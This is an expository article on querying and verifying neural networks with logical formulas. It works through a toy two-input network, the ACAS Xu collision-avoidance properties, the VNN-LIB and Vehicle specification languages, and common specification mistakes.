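# Querying neural networks with logical formulas

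## What it means to ask a network for an input

Querying a neural network with a logical formula means writing down a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, then running a program that looks for an input meeting the condition. People normally give a network a photograph and read off the label, whereas in a query they can specify the label and search for a photograph that produces it. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) start with a photograph of a deer and search for an image that the network labels a truck and whose colour values each differ from the original's by less than 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the program finds one, the user can examine a specific mistake. If it proves that no such image exists, the user knows that the network doesn't make this mistake on any image within that range, which includes more images than anyone could test.

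Pictures are the most familiar inputs, but not the only ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

### A classifier as a function

In a query, a classifier is treated as a function from one list of numbers to another. The input list might hold the brightness of every pixel in an image. The output list holds one score, or logit, for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Layers of nodes connect the input to the output. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. In this literature, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which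 leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The weights are fixed once training ends, so the only unknowns are the inputs.

A ReLU either passes its number on or outputs 0, so the network is piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. School algebra is therefore enough to follow a search program, at least on a very small network. The network below has two inputs (x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1), two hidden nodes and two classes (A and B).

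h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

score A = h1, score B = h2

The example network has not been trained to recognise anything, but its input can be thought of as a photograph with two pixels. The search takes place near a known input, called the reference input, which here is (0.6, 0.2). At this input, x1 − x2 is 0.4, so score A is 0.4. The ReLU turns x1 + x2 − 1, which is −0.2, into 0, so score B is 0 and the label is A.

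### The query

Searching for a different label near the reference input requires a measure of distance. A very common choice is the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference between corresponding values of the two inputs. The point (0.8, 0.6) differs from the reference input by 0.2 in x1 and by 0.4 in x2, so its distance is 0.4. The inputs within a radius ε of the reference input form a square around it, or, for a real photograph, a box with thousands of dimensions. This measure is popular partly because a box is easy to describe, with just a lower and an upper limit on each input value. However, it is a crude measure of what a person would notice, because it allows small changes to every pixel at once but excludes a large change to a single pixel.

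The query for the small network joins its comparisons with "and":

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and |x1 − 0.6| ≤ ε and |x2 − 0.2| ≤ ε and score B > score A

For a given ε, this formula is true or false only once x1 and x2 have values. It is satisfiable if at least one choice of values makes it true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. A choice that makes it true is called a witness. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which specifies the standard file format for such queries, defines satisfiability the same way.

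At ε = 0.4 the query is satisfiable, and (0.8, 0.6) is a witness, where score A is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and score B is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. The input (1.0, 0.2) is just as far from the reference input but is not a witness, because A scores much higher than B there.

| Input | Largest single change | Score A | Score B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | tie |
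| (0.6, 0.51) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.11 | B |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| (1.0, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |

At ε = 0.3 the query is unsatisfiable. Proving this requires an argument that covers every point within the radius, because there are infinitely many and they can't all be tested. Suppose some point within the radius had score B above score A. Score A is never negative, so score B would have to be positive, and would then equal x1 + x2 − 1. Score A is at least x1 − x2, so B could exceed A by at most (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2), which is 2·x2 − 1. But x2 starts at 0.2 and can rise by at most 0.3, to 0.5, so 2·x2 − 1 is at most 0 and no such point exists. Much of the work in this field consists of getting computers to produce such arguments for networks with thousands of nodes.

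### A property and its exceptions

A property is a statement that should hold for all inputs in some region, such as the statement that score A is at least as high as score B for all inputs within ε of (0.6, 0.2). This property fails exactly when some input in that region gives B the higher score, that is, when the query is satisfiable. A witness for the query is then a counterexample to the property, so an engineer usually hopes there is none. If the query is unsatisfiable, the property holds.

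The rest of the subject depends on this duality between proving a property and searching for a counterexample. A program cannot try every input, but it can search for one that violates the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) states the rule in terms of logic, where a formula is valid, meaning true under every choice of values, if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable.

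Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general case with a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output of the network f. The property is "for all (∀) x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", and the matching query is "there exists (∃) an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x))". The query negates only Q, because an input outside the box that the network labels B is not a counterexample to a claim about inputs inside the box.

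Cordeiro and colleagues complain that users of the standard format have had to do this negation by hand. A small slip can change the answer. If someone writes "score B ≥ score A" instead of "score B > score A", the tied point (0.6, 0.5) becomes a witness at ε = 0.3, and the answer for the same network changes from unsatisfiable to satisfiable. With ten classes, the negated condition becomes "some other class scores higher than the right one", which requires nine comparisons joined by "or".

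The duality also has an arithmetical form. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) assigns each input a number that is negative where the network breaks the property, so the property holds if and only if the lowest value in the region is not negative. For the small network, that number can be score A minus score B. Its lowest value is 0 at radius 0.3 and −0.2 at radius 0.4, where it occurs at (0.8, 0.6). A search for a witness can therefore work by changing the input step by step to lower this number.

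### What a test set leaves out

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs kept out of training. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a test accuracy of 94.78%. When a search program can alter each photograph slightly, the accuracy falls to 0.00%, because the search found a misclassified image near every test photograph that the network had classified correctly. Networks with special training do much better, but accuracy still fell from 93.68% to 73.71% for the network that, in April 2026, topped the leaderboard's ranking for alterations measured by their largest single change.

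Random noise does not have this effect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). When they added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still labelled 51% correctly. When they used a search to find the changes, the network labelled none correctly, though the changes were about a sixteenth of the size. They suggested that inputs found this way are so improbable that a test set rarely or never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test case. They said they did not really understand how often such inputs occur.

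The small network has a mild version of the problem. At ε = 0.31 witnesses exist, but they fill a strip covering about 1.3% of the permitted region. Someone who tried twenty random points there would miss the strip about three times in four, and might well conclude that the label never changes. With two inputs, trying more points fixes this. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs, and random sampling is a very poor way to find a narrow region among so many dimensions.

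Accuracy carries information that a query lacks. It estimates how often the network errs on inputs like those in the test set, whereas a witness is a single input, and nobody can tell from it whether similar inputs will occur in use. A query also requires someone to choose a region of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, so queries use small regions around known inputs instead. A network that labels everything "deer" has no counterexample near any photograph of a deer, at any radius, though its errors would show up immediately on a test set.

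### Falsifiers and verifiers

A search can find a witness, prove that none exists, or end without an answer, usually because time ran out. Ending without an answer doesn't show that the network has no witness, since it may only reflect the limits of the search.

A falsifier is a search method that can find witnesses but cannot show that none exist. The system of Fischer and colleagues is one. It turns the formula into a number that is zero exactly when the formula is true, then lowers that number until it reaches zero or time runs out. Another falsifier, DNNF, competed in the 2021 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Its developers state in the report by Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, that the tool will not prove that a property holds.

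A tool can report "unsatisfiable" without proving it. In the 2026 competition, a tool named SobolBox sampled inputs, searched around the most promising ones, and reported "unsatisfiable" when the range of outputs it had found included no violation. But that range can be narrower than the true one. On the small network at ε = 0.31, a sampler that never landed in the strip would wrongly report "unsatisfiable". SobolBox's developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool's description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

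A verifier is a tool that can show that a query is unsatisfiable. It is sound if its "unsatisfiable" answers are always right. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time; *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time. That time can still be impractically long. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst case.

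The proposer of one of the 2026 benchmarks ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on a CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 83.54%. The verifier checked the neighbourhood of each of 10,000 test images, with a radius of 2/255 of the brightness scale and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It proved that the network gives the right label throughout the neighbourhood for 66.04% of the images, and it ran out of time on 658. Subtracting both groups from the correctly labelled images leaves roughly 1,090 that have a wrongly labelled neighbour. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out across six such networks, and that the share was 14.33% on the worst network.

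The 66.04% here and the 73.71% on RobustBench are for different networks, and they also measure different things. RobustBench counts images near which falsifiers found no counterexample, so its figure is an upper bound on the true share of safe images. The competition counts images that were proved safe, so its figure is a lower bound.

Witnesses seem easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, runs a standard search for counterexamples, tries one quick family of proofs, and then stops. On the main track it found 1,007 witnesses and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 and 1,982. SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks, so these totals somewhat overstate the winner's advantage. Witnesses are also easier to check, since anyone can run the network on the proposed input. When two tools disagree, the organisers therefore put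 the burden of proof on the one that reports a counterexample. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Searching and proving began as separate lines of work. To Albarghouthi's knowledge, Pulina and Tacchella were the first to encode a network as constraints for verification, in 2010. In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which made the search for wrongly labelled neighbours a subject of its own. In 2017, Reluplex gave exact answers for aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. In 2019, DL2 added a declarative query language that let users state any condition they liked, so the search for a wrongly labelled neighbour became one query among many. The competition began a year later and soon adopted a common file format, VNN-LIB, but it had no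 formal definition, and tools came to accept incompatible variants. In May 2026, Roy and colleagues published a formal definition that gives every well-formed query a precise mathematical meaning.

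## Writing the question as a formula

To write a query, the user first chooses the variables, normally one for every input value and one for every score, and then sets limits on the inputs and a condition on the scores. To check a property, the user has to negate its output condition, because the tool looks for an input that makes the formula true. Finally, the user writes the query in a format that a tool accepts. The formula for the small network fits on one line, but formulas for real networks are very long, and the answer can depend on details that are easy to overlook, such as whether the highest or the lowest score wins and which units of measurement the network uses.

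### From "truck" to nine comparisons

The query language of Fischer and colleagues resembles SQL, the usual language for questioning a database. In it, the search for an altered deer that the network labels a truck looks like this:

```
find   i[32, 32, 3]
where  i in [0, 255],
       ‖i - deer‖∞ > 5,
       ‖i - deer‖∞ < 25,
       class(NN(i)) = 9
init   i = deer
```

The `find` line names the unknown and its shape, here 32 rows, 32 columns and 3 colours, or 3,072 numbers. The `where` lines hold the condition, with commas standing for "and". The optional `init` line, which the original query omits, sets the value from which the search starts. It can affect whether the search finds a witness in time, but not whether one exists. A query can also end with a `return` line, which names something to compute from the witness. For example, `return NN(i)` would give the network's output for the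 image found. Without a `return` line, the user gets the image itself. The user defines the network `NN` and the photograph `deer` outside the query, and DL2 loads them.

Each condition is shorthand for a great many comparisons. The first, `i in [0, 255]`, puts a lower and an upper limit on each of the 3,072 values, which makes 6,144 bounds. In the CIFAR-10 dataset, class 9 is "truck", and `class(NN(i)) = 9` stands for nine comparisons:

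score 0 < score 9 and score 1 < score 9 and … and score 8 < score 9

Fischer and colleagues compare probabilities instead of scores, but the result is the same because the usual conversion from scores to probabilities keeps their order. All nine comparisons are necessary. If the user required only that "truck" score higher than "deer" (class 4), an image that the network labels a ship could also count as a witness.

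The two distance conditions expand differently. The largest difference from the deer is below 25 only if every difference is below 25, so this condition becomes another 6,144 comparisons joined by "and". These combine easily with the pixel range. Where the deer photograph has the value 120, the new value must lie between 95 and 145, and where it has the value 10, the new value must be at least 0 and below 35. The largest difference is above 5 if at least one difference is above 5, so that condition becomes 6,144 comparisons joined by "or", two for each value (more than 5 above the original, or more than 5 below it). Changing one colour value of one pixel by more than 5 is enough to satisfy it.

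This "or" affects the choice of tool. The upper limit on distance leaves a single box of permitted images, and many search methods handle boxes well. The lower limit cuts a smaller box out of the middle, leaving a union of 6,144 overlapping boxes. DL2 can handle this because it turns the whole formula into one number and tries to lower it, but a verifier might have to treat the boxes one by one. The formula also allows fractional pixel values, so a witness may contain a value such as 96.3, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

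### A property of a collision-avoidance network

Katz and colleagues studied aircraft networks from a system called ACAS Xu. Its developers had worked with a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The networks that could replace it need less than 3 MB. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). They all have the same five inputs, and the table shows how property 3 limits these inputs.

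| Input | Meaning | Limits in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| θ | direction of the other aircraft, measured from the own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| ψ | heading of the other aircraft, relative to the own heading | at least 3.10 radians |
| v_own | own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the other aircraft | at least 960 feet per second |

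The outputs are five scores, y1 to y5. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing faulty networks, lists them in order as clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The recommended action is the one with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier's answer is usually the class with the highest score.

Under property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. If P stands for all the limits in the table, the property is:

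for all (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int): P implies (y1 > y2 or y1 > y3 or y1 > y4 or y1 > y5)

The query that looks for a counterexample is:

there exists (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int) with P and y1 ≤ y2 and y1 ≤ y3 and y1 ≤ y4 and y1 ≤ y5

Negating the property leaves P unchanged, turns each ">" into "≤" and turns each "or" into "and". The property holds at an input if any of the four turns has a better score than "clear of conflict", so it fails only if "clear of conflict" scores at least as well as all four. For the deer photograph, the negated property instead joins its nine comparisons with "or", so one true comparison is enough to break the property.

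Katz and colleagues ran this query on 42 of the 45 networks and proved it unsatisfiable on each, in just under eight hours in total. They left out the three networks for encounters where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft had at least 60 seconds of vertical separation left. In those encounters, "clear of conflict" may well be good advice even with another aircraft straight ahead.

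The formula covers much less than its description in words. At the speeds in the table, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet away they are less than a second from meeting. The proof does not cover an approach at 3,000 feet. The formula also allows only a narrow range of headings. Angles in ACAS Xu run from −π to π, so "at least 3.10" leaves only the headings from 3.10 to about 3.14, which lie just to one side of exactly opposite. A heading of −3.12 is as close to head-on as 3.12, but the formula excludes it. Property 6, which concerns distant aircraft, includes both sides by limiting θ to "0.7 to 3.141592, or −3.141592 to −0.7".

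The ten properties also differ in what they require of the scores. Property 1 compares a score with a fixed number: when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. Under the same limits on the inputs, property 2 requires that this score never be the highest of the five, which would make "clear of conflict" the worst choice. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks for which they report a result, but the behaviour was later found to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away. The mistake was therefore in the property rather than the search. A counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations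 had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

### The standard file format

DL2's language works only with DL2, but most verifiers share the VNN-LIB format. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes its first version. One file contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that many machine-learning programs can export, and a separate text file contains the conditions. The notation for the conditions comes from SMT-LIB, the standard language of general-purpose logic solvers. It puts each operator before the things it applies to, so "x ≤ 1" becomes `(<= x 1.0)`.

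For the small network at radius 0.4, x1 may lie between 0.2 and 1. The radius alone would let x2 lie between −0.2 and 0.6, but the input range raises the lower limit to 0. In VNN-LIB 1.0, which counts from zero, the conditions are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.2))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))
(assert (> Y_1 Y_0))
```

All the assertions must hold together, so a new line means "and". The notation has no absolute value, so the user has to write |x1 − 0.6| ≤ 0.4 as two bounds, as above. Its only connectives are "and" and "or", so the user must carry out any negation before writing the file. It also has no "for all", because the tool looks for one input that satisfies all the assertions.

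Version 1.0 had no formal definition, so even the variable names were unsettled. Demarchi and colleagues require them to match the names in the ONNX file, while Roy and colleagues describe a convention in which names starting with X denote inputs and those starting with Y denote outputs.

Images caused further trouble because each value in an image has a row, a column and a colour. Demarchi and colleagues allow the user to write all three positions in the variable's name or to number all the values in one long list. They say the list is in row-major order, in which the last position changes fastest, but their formula makes the first position change fastest. In a 32×32×3 image, the value at row 2, column 5, colour 1 is number 208 under the description and number 1,186 under the formula. Two developers who followed the paper carefully could therefore put the same limit on different pixels.

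Cordeiro and colleagues also complain about the length of VNN-LIB 1.0 files. Their example, a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs, takes one line in mathematics and a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0. The format cannot define something once and reuse it, or refer to a dataset. A user with 100 photographs normally writes a script that generates 100 long files, and an error in the script affects them all.

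### Conditions built into the network

Some conditions could not be expressed in VNN-LIB 1.0. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes two benchmarks whose proposers got around this by changing the network.

The first, LinearizeNN, concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its proposers had approximated the network with a set of simple linear formulas and wanted to know whether the true output always stays close to the approximation. That condition has the form

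A·x + b + lower margin ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + upper margin

where x is the network's input, y is its output, and A and b are fixed numbers. It compares the output with an expression that contains the input, which the format did not allow. The proposers therefore added a connection that carries the inputs past all the layers to the output, followed by one more layer that computes the linear formula. After that, the condition needed only outputs.

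The same trick works on the small network. Suppose someone asks whether score B is ever higher than x2. The network can get a third output, equal to score B minus x2, and the query then needs only the condition that the third output is above 0. (It is unsatisfiable. Score B is either 0 or x1 + x2 − 1, and x1 is at most 1.)

The networks in the second benchmark, ml4acopf, predict how to run a power grid. Its proposers wanted to know how badly a prediction can violate the grid's physical and technical limits, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line. Calculating a violation requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express, so the proposers added a second part to each network that computes the violations from the prediction. The query then only has to compare a violation with a tolerance.

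One drawback of this approach is that the tool must handle whatever the proposers added, and a verifier built for ReLU networks may have no method for sines. Roy and colleagues also object to the related practice of merging several networks into one file, because the file being verified is no longer the one that runs in practice. An error in the added part can produce a false counterexample or hide a real one. In another benchmark, NN4Sys, the original application uses a tree of small networks in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Tools could not easily handle this selection, so the proposers replaced the tree with a single larger network trained to do the same job. A proof about the larger network does not verify the original tree.

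### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theory the following May. A file in the new format begins with a version number, then declares the network, and then lists the assertions. After the version line, the small network's query at radius 0.4 is:

```
(declare-network small
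  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.6))
(assert (> Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The declaration specifies that the network takes two input numbers and returns two output numbers. The type `real` lets the tool calculate with exact real numbers, as in the hand calculations for the small network. A type such as `float32` stands for the rounded arithmetic of an actual computer. The names `small`, `X` and `Y` need not appear in the ONNX file, because the user links the declaration to a file when starting the tool. A developer can therefore export the network again with different internal names without changing the query.

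A formal grammar now defines the syntax of these files, and type rules reject some files that follow the grammar but make no sense. For example, a file that mentions `X[2]` fails because the small network has no third input. A file also fails if it compares a whole-number variable with 0.5 or compares numbers of two different types. Users can run these checks before starting a long search, for example with the VNN-LIB package for Python, which reads a file and checks its types.

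Defining what a query means was harder. An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, but a VNN-LIB file depends on a network stored separately in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition and changes with every release. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, only as an operator that takes an input and a filter "and computes the output".

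Roy and colleagues deal with this by introducing a "network theory", a list of what any file format for networks must supply before a query can have a meaning. The list includes the number types, the mathematical function that each network computes, and the rules for comparing, adding and multiplying numbers of each type. They define VNN-LIB entirely in terms of this list. For example, to evaluate `(> Y[1] Y[0])` at some input, one applies the network's function, as given in the theory, and compares the two outputs using the theory's rule for ">". When a new release of ONNX adds a number type, someone has to update the theory, but VNN-LIB itself stays the same. The definition would also work for networks in PyTorch's own format. To rule out contradictions, Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical definitions and proofs.

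A query has an exact meaning only once somebody supplies an exact theory of ONNX. A working group has been writing a formal definition of part of ONNX since 2024, but according to Roy and colleagues it had not announced a release date by 2026. Still, if two tools disagree about what convolution does, the fault lies in the theory of ONNX or in one of the tools, so nobody needs to argue about how to read the query.

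Version 2.0 also allows declarations for several networks and for hidden neurons. A comparison can mix inputs and outputs, so whether score B ever exceeds x2 can now be written in one line, `(assert (> Y[1] X[1]))`. It is not clear how much of this is new. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things that version 1.0 lacked, while Roy and colleagues say that both versions have the same arithmetic. These statements are hard to reconcile without a grammar for version 1.0, though the LinearizeNN proposers evidently felt they could not rely on that version to support linear arithmetic. The ml4acopf proposers would still need their workaround, because version 2.0 offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

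Benchmark proposers adopted the new version quickly. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks on the main track came in both versions, and four of the six on the extended track came only in version 2.0. Tools often used the old files when the new ones contained something they did not support. The parser of one new tool, Agate, could not yet read strict inequalities such as ">".

### Units, and a language that handles them

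A query can be valid VNN-LIB and still describe the wrong inputs. Property 3 is written in feet and radians, but the ACAS Xu networks take normalised inputs, so a program rescales each measurement before the network receives it. Copying "1,500" straight into a query would specify a distance far beyond the range the network was built for. The documentation of DNNV, a framework for running several verifiers, mentions the normalisation when explaining how to write property 3. The guide to CAISAR, another specification platform, warns that its numbers differ from the written ACAS Xu specification for this reason.

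The small network can show how such mistakes affect the answer. Suppose a camera records its two inputs as brightness values from 0 to 255, and a program divides each value by 255. The reference input (0.6, 0.2) then represents the photograph (153, 51), and a radius of 0.3 corresponds to 76.5 brightness levels. The correct query at this radius is unsatisfiable.

| What the user does | Inputs that the query allows | Answer |
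|---|---|---|
| Divides everything by 255 once | x1 from 0.3 to 0.9, x2 from 0 to 0.5 | unsatisfiable |
| Forgets to divide the radius | every input from 0 to 1 | satisfiable, for example at (0.5, 1) |
| Divides the radius twice | inputs within about 0.0012 of the reference | unsatisfiable |
| Forgets to divide the reference input | none | unsatisfiable |

The second row would probably alarm the user, who would then look at the witness and find the mistake. The last two are more dangerous because they give the same answer as the correct query, even though one covers almost nothing and the other covers nothing.

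Many programs also subtract an average before they divide. The subtraction moves every input by the same amount and doesn't change the distance between two inputs, so only the division applies to the radius. For example, if the program subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25, a radius of 0.1 should become 0.4. Applying both steps by mistake gives −1.6, and no input lies within a negative radius.

Vehicle is a specification language that is meant to prevent such errors. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between real-world quantities and the numbers a network works with. In Vehicle, the user can write the conversion as part of the specification and state the property in the original units. For the small network with its camera, a specification might look like this:

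```
type Photo = Tensor Rat [2]

@network
small : Photo -> Tensor Rat [2]

normalise : Photo -> Photo
normalise p = foreach i . p ! i / 255

near : Photo -> Bool
near p = 76.5 <= p ! 0 <= 229.5 and 0 <= p ! 1 <= 127.5

@property
staysA : Bool
staysA = forall p . near p =>
  small (normalise p) ! 0 >= small (normalise p) ! 1
```

The exclamation mark picks one element from a list, so `p ! 0` is the first brightness value. The last lines mean that the network scores A at least as high as B for every photograph p near the reference. The user writes the property that should hold, using `forall`, and the compiler negates it. The compiler has to turn this specification into a query about the network's own inputs, with x1 between 0.3 and 0.9, x2 between 0 and 0.5, and score B above score A.

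Vehicle's types include the size of each list, so the compiler can reject a specification that gives a two-input network three numbers. A specification can also refer to a dataset and state one property for each image in it, so users don't need a script to generate hundreds of files. CAISAR offers much of this too. Cordeiro and colleagues say that it connects to far more tools than Vehicle, but that its types cannot record the size of an input.

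Neither language can check whether 255 is the right number. If the training program divided by 256, the Vehicle specification and every query generated from it would be slightly wrong. The mistake is easier to find in Vehicle, though, because the number appears only once, in a line that a colleague can compare with the training program. In a VNN-LIB file, the user has already used it to calculate thousands of limits.

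### Mistakes that still produce an answer

A tool will return an answer even when the formula is wrong. The most basic mistake is to forget the negation, which is easy to do because papers give the output condition in a VNN-LIB file opposite meanings. Demarchi and colleagues treat it as the safe zone, where the output should stay. In the competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, the file describes a counterexample. Suppose a user wants to check that the small network keeps label A within a radius of 0.3 and writes the safe condition, "score A at least as high as score B", into the file. A competition tool will return "satisfiable", and it may well give the reference input itself as the supposed counterexample.

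When a property involves many classes, a subtler error is to join comparisons with "and" where the query needs "or". To check that a photograph keeps the label "deer", the query must accept any image where at least one of the nine other classes beats "deer". If the user writes the nine comparisons as separate assertions, VNN-LIB joins them with "and", and only an image where "deer" comes last can be a witness. An image where "truck" scores 3, "deer" 2 and everything else 1 is a counterexample, but this query excludes it. The tool may then report "unsatisfiable" for a network that makes the mistake the user was checking for. The nine comparisons belong inside a single `or`. In property 3 of ACAS Xu, the four comparisons can be separate assertions because the negated property joins them with "and".

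The direction of the comparison also matters, because ACAS Xu picks the lowest score. A user accustomed to image classifiers, which pick the highest, might write the query for property 3 with "≥" instead of "≤". The tool would then look for encounters where the network ranks "clear of conflict" worst, as it should when another aircraft is about to hit.

Sometimes a formula and its explanation differ. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate their format with an adaptive cruise control network that suggests how much a car should accelerate. Their formula limits the suggestion to between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives the range as −1 to 3. A tool would check the formula, while a reader who trusted the sentence would misjudge how hard the car may brake.

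An empty input region makes any property true. If no input meets the limits, no input can break the property, and the tool correctly reports "unsatisfiable". Common causes are unit errors and swapped limits. For example, swapping the limits on x2 in the small network at radius 0.4 requires x2 to be at least 0.6 and at most 0. The query is then unsatisfiable, although the correct one has a witness at (0.8, 0.6). The type rules of VNN-LIB 2.0 do not catch this because each line is valid by itself. A simple test is to delete the condition on the scores and run the query again. Any input within the limits is then a witness, so if the tool still reports "unsatisfiable", the region is empty. Another useful check is whether the reference input lies inside the region.

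On the small network, the choice between ">" and "≥" changes the answer at every radius from 0.2 to 0.3. The query "B at least A" is satisfiable from a radius of 0.2, because both scores are 0 at (0.4, 0.4), whereas "B above A" needs a radius of more than 0.3. Both ReLUs output 0 over an area of inputs, not just at that point, and at a radius of 0.25 the tied inputs fill about 2% of the permitted region.

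Which version is right depends on how the surrounding program handles a tie. Many programs pick the first class in the list, as the standard function in the Python library NumPy does. The small network would then still output A at (0.4, 0.4), so the strict comparison matches its behaviour. If a tie counts as a failure, for example because the program must not act on an undecided result, the query needs "≥". Cordeiro and colleagues' robustness example for Vehicle also treats a tie as a counterexample, because it requires the correct class to score higher than every other class.

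## Questions about pairs of inputs, several networks, hidden neurons and generated images

Some useful conditions involve more than one input to a single network and its scores. To check whether a higher income can ever lower a loan applicant's score, the user needs a formula that compares two applicants. Checking whether a compressed network still behaves like the original requires a formula that includes both networks. Other conditions concern a neuron inside the network, or images that a second network generates. In each case the user declares extra variables and searches for values as before, but the search can become much harder.

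### Pairs of inputs

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input can move the output in only one direction. The NN4Sys benchmark includes networks that estimate how many records a database search will return. Kaulen and colleagues explain that such a network should give a larger output for the larger of two inputs, so some of the benchmark's queries check this.

On the small network, the output to study can be A's lead, h1 − h2, which is score A minus score B. Raising x2 should favour B, so the property is that A's lead never rises as x2 rises. A counterexample consists of two inputs with the same x1:

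there exist x1, x2, x2′ between 0 and 1 with x2 ≤ x2′ and lead(x1, x2′) > lead(x1, x2)

This query is unsatisfiable. Raising x2 lowers x1 − x2, so h1 falls or stays the same. It also raises x1 + x2 − 1, so h2 rises or stays the same. Therefore h1 − h2 never rises.

A's lead can fall as x1 rises, because x1 increases h2 as well as h1. At both (0.3, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.8), x1 is smaller than x2, so h1 is 0. Between these points h2 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the lead falls from −0.1 to −0.5. The network labels both inputs B, so neither is a mistake by itself, but together they are a counterexample to the claim that A's lead never falls as x1 rises.

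In VNN-LIB 2.0, the user can write this query by declaring the network twice:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(declare-network copy
  (equal-to small)
  (declare-input  V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [2]))

(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> (- Y[0] Y[1]) (- W[0] W[1])))
```

A complete file also needs a version line and eight bounds that keep the four inputs between 0 and 1. The `equal-to` line declares that both names stand for the same network. The two declarations must give their inputs and outputs the same shapes and number types, and the user must supply the same ONNX file for both. A solver can then apply what it deduces about one copy to the other. If it has shown that x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1 in one copy, the same limits hold in the other when both copies' inputs have the same range. Merging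 the copies into one file, as version 1.0 required, hides that the two halves are identical. Roy and colleagues say that sharing deductions makes solvers drastically more efficient, though the gain must depend on how much a given solver can reuse.

Even with sharing, a second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU can be on or off, so the number of combinations that a search may have to consider is squared, from 4 to 16 on the small network. The difficulty also depends on the size of the region. Both ReLUs can switch over the whole square, but within a radius of 0.1 of (0.6, 0.2), x1 − x2 is always positive and x1 + x2 − 1 is never positive, so neither ReLU switches and the network is a linear formula.

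According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), the verifiers available in 2017 could not handle properties of this kind over the whole input range, but newer methods could. The paper suggests that trained networks may use far fewer combinations than are possible in principle.

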